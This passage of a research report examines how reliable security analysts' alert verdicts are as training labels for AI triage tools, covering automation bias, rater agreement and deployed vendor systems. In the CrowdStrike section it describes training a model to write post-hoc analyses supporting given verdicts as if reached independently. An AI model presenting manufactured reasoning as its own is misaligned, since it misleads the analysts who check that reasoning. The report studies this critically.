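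Neither study found that the amount of work mattered, so they conflict less than they may seem to. In Ancker and colleagues' data, acceptance depended on how many alerts came at once and how often they repeated. The nurses' calls differed from these alerts because each came from a new patient who wanted help, and nurses had no reason to conclude that most calls were worthless. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff similarly link fatigue to irrelevant and badly timed alerts. Some reported less fatigue from alerts they considered useless, because they had stopped relying on them.

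What people call alert fatigue may therefore be partly a learned belief that a certain kind of alert is seldom worth reading. Someone can hold that belief just as easily at the start of a shift as at the end. If the same is true in a SOC, the least reliable labels are those on alerts from the most repetitive rules, and discarding verdicts from the last hours of a shift would remove good labels and keep bad ones.

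This inference has limits, because Andersson and colleagues didn't check whether the ratings were right either. If tired nurses rated some calls too high and others too low, the average rating would stay the same. The nurses also had a decision-support system to guide them through each call, and few handled anything close to the thousands of mostly harmless alerts that reach a SOC every day.

### Seeing an AI verdict first

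More and more analysts see an AI tool's opinion before they form their own. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on such advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

The most direct evidence for security comes from Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent, and recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdict on every email with a short explanation, and its queue started with the emails the agent had labeled malicious. A third group got the queue in the same order but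 knew nothing about the agent.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible explanation for the wrong answer. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. Bono told the group that saw the verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

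| Agent's verdict | True class | Analysts' error | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not malicious | Malicious | Missed it | 17% | 46% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | Flagged it | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious | Malicious | Missed it | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Harmless | Flagged it | 48% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly called an email "not malicious", analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Its correct "not malicious" verdicts kept analysts from wrongly flagging many harmless emails. Its "malicious" verdicts, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference. Analysts seem to have trusted the agent when it called an email harmless but checked for themselves when it called one malicious.

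For the emails that the agent called harmless, analysts' sensitivity in signal detection terms (*d′*) was about 1.3 without the agent and 1.2 with it, while their criterion rose from about −0.3 to 0.5. With the agent, they were nearly as good at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, but they needed more evidence before they would contradict it. A model trained on the unaided analysts' labels for these emails would call one malicious when the true probability that it was malicious was above about 0.31. If the labels came from analysts who had seen the agent's verdict, that threshold would be about 0.90.

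These figures are rough because each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had called harmless, which gives the 46% a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The order of the queue may also have contributed to the difference between the groups. Analysts with the agent saw its mistake in a run of 20 emails that were otherwise harmless, while the comparison group had malicious emails scattered through the whole queue. The group that got the sorted queue without the verdicts could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's breakdown by type of email leaves that group out.

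Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails that the agent considers harmless, since they will mostly agree with it. The product closes these emails by itself, which is a good way to save time. Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, counting only the emails that the agent leaves for people to review.

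Showing analysts the agent's verdict and letting the agent close emails automatically both reduce the number of corrections available as training data. Suppose the agent wrongly clears 100 malicious emails. Analysts who hadn't seen its verdict would correct 83 of them, and analysts who had seen it would correct 54. If the agent closes the emails automatically, nobody corrects any. A developer who used the 54 corrections and 46 confirmations as labels also couldn't tell from the records that the agent had influenced these labels.

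A developer can avoid this influence by hiding the agent's verdict on a random sample of emails until the analyst has recorded their own. The labels from that sample would still contain the analysts' mistakes, including flagging harmless emails as malicious. Unaided analysts in the trial did this often, perhaps because Bono gave them four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one.

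### What remains untested on working analysts

Tilted errors have the strongest experimental support, from the searches for rare targets and from Bono's trial. Dutt and colleagues' training experiment supports scattered errors, but it concerns inexperience more than overload. In Layman and Roden's experiment, the results for individual alerts show case-dependent errors. Ancker and colleagues' findings on repeated reminders also give reason to expect such errors in a SOC.

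None of these studies measured how a long queue or a long shift affects working analysts' accuracy. Bono's participants were professionals, but each judged only 25 emails, under controlled conditions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how the presentation of a tool's confidence affects analysts' decisions to escalate. Field trials are starting to appear. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers built an AI assistant inside a working SOC, and experienced analysts used it for four months. But the analysts chose when to use it, so a comparison of verdicts with and without the assistant would partly reflect which alerts they used it on.

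A SOC could run the missing experiment by planting attacks during overlapping shifts, when tired and rested analysts work from the same queue. It would need about 290 planted attacks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%. At ten a day across both groups, that would take about two months. A higher miss rate could mean either lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion for flagging alerts. To distinguish the two, the SOC would also need the false-flag rate, which it could measure by planting harmless alerts or carefully rechecking real ones.

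## Agreement studies: whether experts label the same threat alike

Agreement between analysts is easier to measure than accuracy, because a SOC only has to show several analysts the same alerts and compare their verdicts. The few studies that have done this found that experts nearly always agree on easy alerts and often disagree on hard ones. Combining several verdicts on each alert removes errors that only a few analysts make, but not errors that most of them share.

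### Kappa and rare classes

Two analysts can agree often without looking at any evidence. If each closes a random 99% of alerts, they will give the same verdict on about 98% of them. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance predicts.

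Kappa can be 0 even when reviewers agree on almost every label, a well-known difficulty that arose in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022). The study used several tools to look for security flaws in a medical records system. Two researchers independently reviewed 693 of the 698 alerts from one tool, Sonarqube. One called 12 alerts false positives and the other called none, so they agreed on 681 alerts, or 98.3%. The agreement expected by chance is the probability that both say "real" plus the probability that both say "false positive", which is 98.3% × 100% + 1.7% × 0%, or 98.3%. Kappa is 0 because the observed and expected agreement are equal. After a third researcher settled the disagreements, the final count was 4 false positives among the 698 alerts.

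*Code as a Weapon* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox. When nearly every item belongs to one class, the agreement expected by chance approaches 1 and the denominator approaches 0, so a few disagreements can lower the score sharply. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends also reporting the percentage agreement and a measure that resists the paradox, such as Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one class is rare. Gwet's formula gives a score of 0.98 for the two Sonarqube reviewers.

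For a SOC, the kappa of 0 is more informative than the 0.98, because the reviewers did not agree on any false positives, and in a SOC the rare class would be the attacks. A rare class does not always produce a low kappa. With another of Elder and colleagues' tools, only 28 of 550 alerts were false positives, yet kappa was 0.97.

A simple check is to count only the alerts that at least one reviewer put in the rare class. For Sonarqube, the reviewers agreed on none of these 12. For a second code scanner, they agreed on 93.1% of all alerts, with a kappa of 0.22, but the published percentages imply they agreed on only 3 of the 21 alerts that either had called a false positive.

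Kappa also varies with the base rate, which makes studies hard to compare. Suppose two analysts each miss 40% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless alerts, as the overloaded team does, and make their mistakes independently. On the earlier example's 20,000 alerts, of which 1% are attacks, they would agree 98.5% of the time and have a kappa of 0.32. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, they would agree 76% of the time and have a kappa of 0.42.

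### Twelve analysts and six alerts

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on SOC analysts. The researchers gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases from its past alerts. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm and write down why, working alone with their usual tools but without AI. Benign positives counted as false alarms. The researchers had checked the right answers against incident reports and the SOC's inventory of devices.

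| Case | Answer key | Right verdicts | Right explanations | Pairs of analysts who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled scan for software flaws | False alarm | 12 of 12 | 8 | 66 of 66 (100%) |
| 2. Permitted traffic from developers | False alarm | 11 of 11 | 1 | 55 of 55 (100%) |
| 3. Blocked connection to an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 of 12 | 5 | 39 of 66 (59%) |
| 4. Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 of 12 | 2 | 39 of 66 (59%) |
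| 5. Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 of 11 | 3 | 37 of 55 (67%) |
| 6. Malicious PowerShell script | True alarm | 10 of 11 | 4 | 45 of 55 (82%) |

The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 cases (83%), or 87% of the 69 they answered. Moosmann and colleagues don't report agreement between analysts, but it can be calculated from their results for each person. Among answered cases, 281 of 363 pairs of verdicts matched (77%), for a kappa of about 0.5. Clinicians agreed less often about some computer-generated alerts. In one group of reviewers in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), pairs agreed on 61–73% of alerts, with kappas between 0.23 and 0.45.

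Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation. (The counts for each case add up to 23.) In Case 2, the traffic was harmless because a firewall rule expressly allowed it for developers. Eleven analysts called it a false alarm, but only one gave that reason. Another wrote "download Ubuntu", an operating system. This SOC wants analysts to investigate software downloads because they can conceal an attack, so that reason would have justified the opposite verdict. A model that learned from the verdict alone would get a correct label, but a tool that stored the explanation as a lesson might start closing alerts about software downloads.

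People also disagree about which explanations are right. The three researchers who graded the explanations gave the same grade 82% of the time. One initially rejected "developer test" as too vague, though it was the only explanation for Case 2 that the team finally accepted.

Moosmann and colleagues report that neither confidence nor experience predicted the quality of an analyst's explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good ones. The researchers credit their three "top-performing" analysts with a better method, such as checking several log fields and comparing them with the device inventory. But two of those three explained only two cases correctly, fewer than an analyst outside the group, and 12 participants are too few to rule out an effect of experience. Still,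 the study gives developers little reason to give more weight to labels from senior or confident analysts.

Time pressure may account for some of the errors, since most participants said 30 minutes was too short, but one of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes. In an earlier study by Kersten and colleagues, which Moosmann and colleagues summarise, four analysts took a median of 10 minutes per alert and got 36 of 40 verdicts right. That is 90%, only slightly better than the newer study's 87%, and the alerts were different. Analysts in the newer study couldn't consult each other, which 11 of the 12 said they normally do when unsure. Verdicts in a SOC's records may therefore agree more often than these did, but they are less independent.

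### When the answer key is in doubt

Moosmann and colleagues class Case 4 as a false alarm in their paper's table but call it "a true alarm" in a footnote. The case involved more than 31,000 records of a device contacting a Microsoft address that Windows computers use to test their internet connection. They explain in the footnote that this traffic is normally legitimate, but that this device should never have produced it.

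If the footnote is right, only the three dissenters among the 12 analysts were correct. The overall score falls from 60 to 54 correct answers out of 72, or 75%. Agreement between the analysts stays at 77%, because it doesn't depend on the answer key. The researchers had access to the SOC's documents and only six cases to check, yet their paper still gives two different answers for one case. A SOC that labels thousands of alerts for a test set should expect some wrong labels too.

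A similar problem arose when Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE, a system that classifies an alert using the alerts that came before it on the same computer. The weight DeepCASE gives each earlier alert can serve as an explanation of its decision. To check these explanations, an expert from a security operations center (SOC) took several hundred alerts from replayed attacks and rated how relevant the earlier alerts were to each one. A second expert from the same SOC independently rated a random 11% of them.

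Teuwen and colleagues compared the two experts' ratings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both spread their weights in the same proportions and 0 when they pick entirely different alerts. About 40% of the ratings were identical and more than 60% scored above 0.8, but about 20% scored below 0.4. The researchers first describe this as high agreement and use the first expert's ratings as the truth. Later they note that the experts agreed with each other about as much as DeepCASE agreed with the first expert, so the study can't support strong conclusions about whether DeepCASE's explanations are correct. The experts struggled most when none of the earlier alerts seemed relevant. Because they were rating evidence rather than classifying the alert, they might have classified it alike even when their ratings were very different.

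### Severity scores and antivirus engines

Larger studies have measured agreement on other security judgments. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate how serious a software flaw is. Scorers answer eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. One question, called Scope, is whether a flaw in one component can affect others. For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants answered no and 40% yes, so two randomly chosen people would agree about 52% of the time.

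The split was the same for all five flaws, and the majority answered no each time. Under the guidelines, that answer was right for three of the flaws and wrong for the other two, both of which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated scores, 27 went up a level or more and 24 went down, so most of the changes look like scattered error rather than a shift toward stricter or more lenient scoring. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues had found that experience helped. People who consulted the official guidelines while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

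Antivirus programs disagree as well, but their errors are not independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes a 2020 study in which Zhu and colleagues had antivirus engines rescan 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. They found five groups of engines whose verdicts changed at similar times, and concluded that vendors widely copy each other's labels. If ten engines label a file malicious, the result may therefore reflect far fewer than ten independent assessments.

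Low agreement can also mean that tools detect different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Kappa was between 0.045 and 0.082 for every pair of scanners, and of the skills with any warning, 82% were flagged by only one scanner. One of the three reports risky features, which harmless skills can also have, so its warnings aren't verdicts on whether a skill is malicious.

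### Combining several verdicts

The obvious way to resolve disagreement is to collect several verdicts on each alert and follow the majority. If three analysts are each wrong on 10% of alerts and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But a majority vote counts everyone equally. *Maat* (2020) cites research showing that some scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses with many security tools, are right more often than others and should count for more.

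In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for working out how much each rater should count, without an answer key. Suppose analysts A, B and C judge the same 1,000 alerts, half of which are attacks. A is wrong on 5% of alerts, while B and C are each wrong on 30%, but nobody knows this. If their errors are independent, all three will agree on 470 alerts. A will disagree with both of the others on 110, and B and C will each be the odd one out on 210. The method then works as follows:

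1. Treat the majority verdict on each alert as the truth for now.
2. Count how often each analyst differs from it. This gives an error rate of 11% for A and 21% each for B and C. (The full method estimates miss rates and false-flag rates separately, but in this example they are equal.)
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each alert is an attack. Suppose A says "attack" and the others say "harmless". A's verdict multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.89/0.11, or 8.09, and each opposing verdict divides them by 0.79/0.21, or 3.76. The odds are then 0.57 to 1, which is a probability of 36%.
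4. Recalculate the error rates, counting such an alert as 36% attack and 64% harmless, and repeat from step 3 until the numbers stop changing.

After one round, the estimated error rate for B and C rises to 25%, because the alerts on which they outvoted A now count partly as their mistakes. That gives A's verdicts more weight in the next round. In the third calculation, A is slightly more likely to be right than B and C when they outvote A. The estimates eventually settle at the true error rates, and the probability that A is right when outvoted settles at 78%. Choosing the more probable class for every alert is then right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for majority voting.

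Getting three verdicts per alert takes three times as much work, so a SOC would probably do it only for a sample of alerts. The developer could use the sample to estimate each analyst's error rate, then use those rates to correct the rest of the labels.

### When raters share a blind spot

The Dawid–Skene method estimates each analyst's reliability from the pattern of agreement among analysts, so it fails when they make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose the queue also contains 100 attacks that imitate routine administration, and all three analysts close every one. They now unanimously close 335 alerts, of which about 30% are attacks, but the method assigns each of these alerts only about a 2% chance of being an attack. It also estimates A's miss rate at 11%, when the true rate has risen to 21%.

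Copying can make the result even worse. Suppose C repeats B's verdict without investigating. B and C now form the majority on every alert, so the method estimates an error rate of 0% for both of them and 32% for A, the best analyst. Its final labels are B's labels, which are right only 70% of the time.

Adding raters doesn't help if most of them are wrong. If each analyst independently misses 60% of a certain kind of attack, a majority vote of three misses 65% of those attacks and a majority vote of nine misses 73%. About 60% of Wunder and colleagues' participants gave the wrong answer for Scope on two flaws, so asking more of them would have made a wrong majority more likely.

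Case 4 may be an example from a real SOC. If the footnote is right, nine analysts made the same mistake, probably because they recognised a familiar Microsoft address. Weighting the analysts by reliability would not have recovered the right answer, because it would have given two of the three dissenters less weight than their colleagues. Moosmann and colleagues list both among the lowest-performing participants, partly because of this case, and both also disagreed with the majority on Case 5.

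Adding AI models as raters doesn't necessarily solve this, because they may share a blind spot too. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detection research, used language models from different families to review 39 cases. It warns that agreement between them "does not establish semantic truth".

A SOC needs planted attacks or careful audits to find a shared blind spot, just as it does to measure the miss rate. Reviewing only the alerts on which analysts disagree would save time but miss all 100 imitation attacks.

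### Error or a different standard

All these methods assume that each alert has one right label and that anyone who gives another is wrong. Some disagreements don't fit this assumption. In the university SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts used an AI assistant on 108 cases. In seven of them the assistant's draft said "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as benign. The researchers found one clear mistake by the assistant and considered the other six "judgment calls". Four of the six involved incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern but that the firewall had already blocked. The assistant classified these by what the traffic appeared to be, while the analysts closed them because it had done no harm. (The analysts read the assistant's draft before deciding, so they might have disagreed with it more often if they had worked independently.)

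Organisations also define an attack differently. The SOC that worked with Teuwen and colleagues counts only successful attacks, and had none among 24.5 million alerts over about five weeks. The original DeepCASE dataset contains about 45,000 attacks among 10.5 million alerts, and Teuwen and colleagues suspect that it counts failed attempts as attacks. If so, a model trained on both datasets would receive blocked attacks labelled "attack" from one and "harmless" from the other, even if no analyst in either SOC had made a mistake.

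The Dawid–Skene method would treat analysts who follow a less common standard as inaccurate. If two analysts count blocked attacks as attacks and a third doesn't, the method estimates a high miss rate for the third and gives that analyst's labels less weight on every other alert too. Another option is to keep the disagreement in the training data, for instance by labelling an alert "75% attack" when nine of 12 analysts call it an attack. That number may be a reasonable estimate of the probability of an attack if the analysts are unsure of the facts, but if they agree on the facts and follow different rules, it only measures the share of analysts who follow each rule.

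Still, much of the disagreement in these studies looks like error. Different standards can't explain why the same person scores the same flaw differently nine months later. Moosmann and colleagues' participants all worked for one SOC, and many complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the device inventory. Different standards probably matter more for blocked attacks, authorised tests and other cases where people can agree on what happened but not on how to label it.

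A SOC can find out whether analysts disagree because of errors or different standards by showing them the same alerts again after a few months and then having them discuss the ones they disagree on. An analyst who gives a different answer the second time, or changes it after seeing a log entry they had overlooked, probably made an error at least once. If two analysts accept the same facts and still give different verdicts, more labels won't resolve the disagreement, and the SOC needs a written rule.

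Written rules can work well for simple judgments. The two researchers who compared the university SOC's reports with the assistant's drafts first coded 30 cases separately, discussed their differences and refined their definitions. They then agreed on 99.2% of their decisions on the other 78 cases, with a kappa of 0.97. Analysts are unlikely to agree that often on verdicts, because deciding whether an alert is an attack is much harder than deciding whether an analyst reused a paragraph. But a SOC could make its verdicts more consistent by recording separately whether the activity was hostile, whether it succeeded and whether anyone needs to act, since two analysts who now disagree about a blocked attack could give the same answers to all three questions.

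## Deployed security tools that learn from analysts

Several companies already train or instruct their triage tools with analysts' feedback, and most of the results they publish show how often the tool agrees with the analysts. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage agents, describes learning from past analyst decisions as the classical way to automate triage. Four systems are documented well enough to check what they learn from: Microsoft's Guided Response, a CrowdStrike classifier, Elastic's triage agents and Baidu's REFINE. Rating buttons are also common, but vendors say much less about what effect the ratings have.

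### Weekly retraining on customers' verdicts

Guided Response is a feature of Microsoft Defender that recommends a classification for each incident (a group of related alerts), shows similar past incidents and suggests actions such as isolating a computer. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how it worked at its launch in April 2024. Every week, Microsoft trained a new classifier for each region on verdicts from customers' analysts. Each classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of a few hundred decision trees. Its inputs included the customer's identity, so it could learn the habits of individual SOCs as well as general patterns.

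When an incident had several verdicts, Microsoft used the majority verdict as the label and counted a tie as a true positive, meaning a real attack. If analysts called one alert an attack and three harmless, Microsoft labeled the incident harmless, even though one real attack alert is enough to make an incident serious.

Another step, meant to save memory, probably did more to make the model cautious. For incidents raised by the same set of detection rules, Microsoft kept at most 1,000 examples of each verdict. Suppose analysts had recorded 50,000 such incidents as benign positives and 500 as true positives. Attacks would make up 1% of the full records but 33% of the 1,500 examples kept, which would make the model much more likely to call such an incident an attack. The limit also reduces what an attacker can gain by flooding the records with harmless alerts.

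To test the model, Freitas and Gharib held back a fifth of the incidents with verdicts. These are the results for one region:

| Analyst's verdict | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

The model matched the analyst on 93% of the 9,160 incidents. Of the 614 mismatches, 81.1% involved the benign-positive class. Freitas and Gharib blame this mainly on the lack of a standard definition, which makes verdicts inconsistent between and within SOCs. Weekly retraining can't fix that, because each new batch of verdicts contains the same mixture of definitions.

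In testing, the tool classified as harmless 220 (19%) of the 1,149 incidents that analysts had called true positives. Freitas and Gharib describe this more serious kind of mistake as rare, at 2.4% of all incidents tested. The deployed tool shows a classification only when it is confident enough to match analysts about 90% of the time. It reaches that level on 41% of incidents, and the paper doesn't give the miss rate for those.

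None of these figures include attacks that analysts closed as harmless, or incidents that nobody classified. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge some bias because analysts don't give verdicts on every type of incident. Their public dataset, GUIDE, contains about a million classified incidents from two weeks in one region. That region had about 4.7 million incidents in a two-week period. If the periods match and the dataset includes every verdict, nearly four in five incidents received no verdict.

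Microsoft also reported that 89% of user responses to the recommendations were positive, counting confirmations against dismissals. The paper doesn't say how many recommendations got a response. As the earlier example of selective feedback showed, users can give 89% positive ratings when only 70% of the outputs are right. The figure is also close to the 90% agreement that Microsoft had set as its threshold for showing a classification, so it may only mean that the tool agreed with analysts about as often in use as in testing. (It covers the other kinds of recommendation too.)

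Researchers have since used GUIDE to test other triage methods. *HESP* (2026) compared two ways of predicting the verdict on incidents it calls "cold-start". One weighed the evidence in the incident, and the other looked up past verdicts. Their scores were almost the same, 0.755 and 0.759, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers concluded that GUIDE's labels reflect organisational policy, so they paused their study of the dataset. But Ndichu and colleagues note that GUIDE lacks the context of the investigations, so the evidence needed to outperform the lookup may instead be missing from the data.

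The 2024 figures may not describe the current product. In April 2026, Microsoft's guide to the feature still listed triage recommendations in the same three classes. It said that the feature learns from previous investigations but gave no training schedule. Administrators can now upload their organisation's response guidelines, and Microsoft has added recommendations based on threat intelligence.

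### Half a million labels in eleven weeks

Khanna and colleagues trained CrowdStrike's classifier on labels from the company's own SOC. They used 388,336 labelled alerts from eight weeks for training, 59,162 from the next two weeks for tuning and 42,686 from the week after for testing, a total of 490,184 human labels in 11 weeks.

The same paper says an analyst spends "on the order of 1 hour" reviewing each alert. Someone working 40 hours a week has 440 hours in 11 weeks, so at an hour per label the work would take about 1,100 full-time analysts doing nothing else. This is a calculation from the paper's figures, and Khanna and colleagues don't report the size of the team. There are several innocent explanations:

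- One investigation may have supplied the label for many related alerts.
- The hour may apply only to alerts that need a full investigation. At five minutes each, about 93 analysts would be enough.
- "On the order of" is a loose phrase. CrowdStrike says elsewhere that its AI assistant saves more than 15 minutes per investigation, and at 15 minutes per label the team would need about 280 people.
- CrowdStrike monitors networks for many customers, so its team may be very large.
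- Analysts may have confirmed suggestions from an earlier triage model, which takes less time than starting from nothing.

These explanations have different consequences for training. If one investigation labelled 20 alerts, a mistake in it appears in all 20 labels. If analysts were confirming a model's suggestions, the labels partly reflect those suggestions. CrowdStrike could help show which explanation is right by publishing the number of separate investigations and the typical time per verdict.

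### Earlier judgements in the model's input

The classifier earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the analyst's label, and it matched 82.6% of labels in the test week. Five general-purpose models without this training matched between 55% and 67% on a sample of 1,000 alerts. Training on analysts' verdicts improved agreement with their labels, but the model may have learned to recognise attacks, to classify alerts the way this SOC does, or both.

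Some of the model's input also comes from people who had already judged the alert or others like it. This can include notes from CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who search for attacks that automatic detection has missed. In their original prompt, the researchers called these notes "highly valuable" and told the model to prioritise them. Another field gives the percentage of detections that turned out to be malicious. In the paper's worked example, this figure was zero for an alert about PowerPoint, and the model cited it as one reason for calling the alert benign. Its main reason, that Windows had started PowerPoint in a normal way, was sound. But the percentage would also be zero if analysts had always closed such alerts without investigating them.

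When the model disagreed with the analyst during training, the researchers gave the original, untrained version the analyst's verdict and told it to write an analysis supporting that verdict as if it had reached the conclusion independently. A larger model then scored how genuine each analysis seemed, and the ones that passed became training examples. If the analyst was right, these examples show the model which evidence it overlooked, but if the analyst was wrong, they teach it to defend the wrong answer convincingly. CrowdStrike presents the model's written reasoning as something analysts can check, but that reasoning is less useful for catching errors if the model has been trained to make them sound reasonable.

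An early experiment suggests that many of analysts' decisions follow simple patterns. Khanna and colleagues had software search for the best written instructions, judged only by agreement with the analysts' labels. The software settled on numeric cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign if the file was common enough, and reached 87.5% on the validation data, compared with 87.7% for the fully trained model. The researchers rejected the cut-offs because they were brittle and produced explanations of little use to analysts. The high agreement could mean that a few fields really do identify most attacks, or that analysts use the same shortcuts.

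### When the closing threshold stops working

CrowdStrike's analysts said they would be comfortable letting software close alerts if 98% of those it closed were benign. The researchers chose a confidence threshold that gave 98.0% on the validation data. On the following week's alerts, the same threshold gave 90.8%, and analysts had labelled the other 9.2% of closed alerts malicious.

The size of the problem depends on how many alerts were malicious. The published accuracy and recall figures for the 1,000-alert sample imply that about 61% were malicious, far more than in a typical SOC's queue. If the whole test week had the same mix, the model would have closed roughly 1,100 alerts that analysts had labelled malicious, about 4% of the total. At 98% precision, it would have closed about 220 of them.

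Khanna and colleagues attribute the fall to differences between the two periods, and recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration. New attacks, new software or a change in how analysts classified alerts could cause such a fall. CrowdStrike's public summary reports 98% precision for the test results and omits the 90.8%. Precision at the threshold for malicious alerts fell much less, from 99.0% on the validation data to 98.9% on the later data.

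### When past closures become the AI's evidence

Elastic's own security team uses AI agents that learn from analysts' verdicts without changing a model's weights. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (2026) describes three agents that handle each alert in turn. The first looks for patterns in how analysts closed cases from the same detection rule over the past 30 days. According to its prompt, the result an analyst picked "should be seen as the truth". The second agent investigates the alert, and the third writes a summary.

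Elastic reports that the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 92% after these changes. It measures accuracy by comparing the AI's verdict with the analyst's reason for closing the case, so the figure is the rate at which the AI agrees with analysts. The improvement can't be attributed to the past closures alone, because Elastic also gave the agents the written investigation guide for each rule and information about staff, such as who had recently joined or was about to leave.

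Using analysts' past closures could make an agent agree with analysts more often without making it better at detecting threats. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 alerts false positives would agree with analysts 96% of the time but be wrong about the other two.

The analysts' workflow changed at the same time as the agents. When agreement was around 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries, so their verdicts were largely their own. Now they see the AI's verdict before recording theirs. Agreeing has become the easiest way to clear the queue, because a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes it. An analyst who disagrees has to choose another reason, and can fill in an optional "AI Incorrect?" field and explain the problem.

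The 92% therefore mixes better AI verdicts with easier assent. Let *a* be the share of cases in which an analyst working alone would have chosen the AI's verdict. Let *s* be the share of the remaining cases in which seeing the AI's verdict makes the analyst adopt it. If nobody moves away from the AI's verdict after seeing it, then

measured agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Very different combinations give the same result:

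| Agreement if analysts worked alone (*a*) | Disagreements that disappear when they see the AI's verdict (*s*) | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0% | 92% |
| 88% | 35% | 92% |
| 84% | 50% | 92% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% |

The 35% comes from Bono's trial. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, the share of analysts who caught it fell from 83% to 54%, so about 35% of those who would have caught it did not. If Elastic's analysts deferred to the AI equally often, its verdicts would match their independent judgement about 88% of the time, and most of the improvement would be real. They may defer more often, since Bono's participants earned points for finding malicious emails and Elastic's analysts have a one-click button for agreeing. But the AI would have made no improvement only if they deferred in 80% of disagreements, which seems unlikely.

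Easy agreement also affects later cases. If the AI wrongly calls an attack benign and an analyst clicks the button, the closure becomes a precedent that the agents treat as true for the next 30 days. The automatically filled notes may reinforce the error, because the prompt labels the case summary as analyst-written and includes an instruction to trust it too. Elastic doesn't say what text the button enters.

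### Recording a verdict before the AI's is shown

A SOC can separate the two effects with the method suggested earlier for emails, hiding the AI's verdict on a random sample:

1. The software picks a random 10% of cases and hides the AI's verdict and summary everywhere, including in chat messages.
2. The analyst investigates and records a verdict.
3. The software reveals the AI's verdict. The analyst may change theirs, and the database keeps both versions.

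Agreement at the second step estimates *a*, and the other 90% of cases provide the figure Elastic already measures. With 300 hidden cases, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 84% from 92%.

The cases in which analysts change their minds are the most informative. If analysts disagreed with the AI on 48 of the 300 cases and then adopted its verdict on half of them, a senior analyst who had seen neither verdict could investigate those 24 in about three working days, at an hour each. If the analysts' first verdicts were usually wrong, the AI is correcting mistakes, but if they were usually right, it is creating them and the final verdicts would make poor training labels.

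Cases where the AI's verdict is hidden take longer, because analysts start without its help. A SOC might want to exempt urgent alerts, but then the results wouldn't cover them. Analysts will also know when the verdict is hidden and may take more care than usual.

This method can't reveal a blind spot that the AI has learned from the analysts, because both will give the same wrong verdict even when each reaches it without access to the other's. Finding such a blind spot still requires planted attacks.

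### A rule against missing recorded threats

REFINE, which researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu developed with East China Normal University, puts more emphasis on missed attacks. A language model turns past decisions into written instructions for a triage agent. Chen and colleagues accept only instructions that would have escalated every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. Among those, they choose the instructions that produce decisions matching the analysts' most often. If no instructions pass, people keep handling all the alerts.

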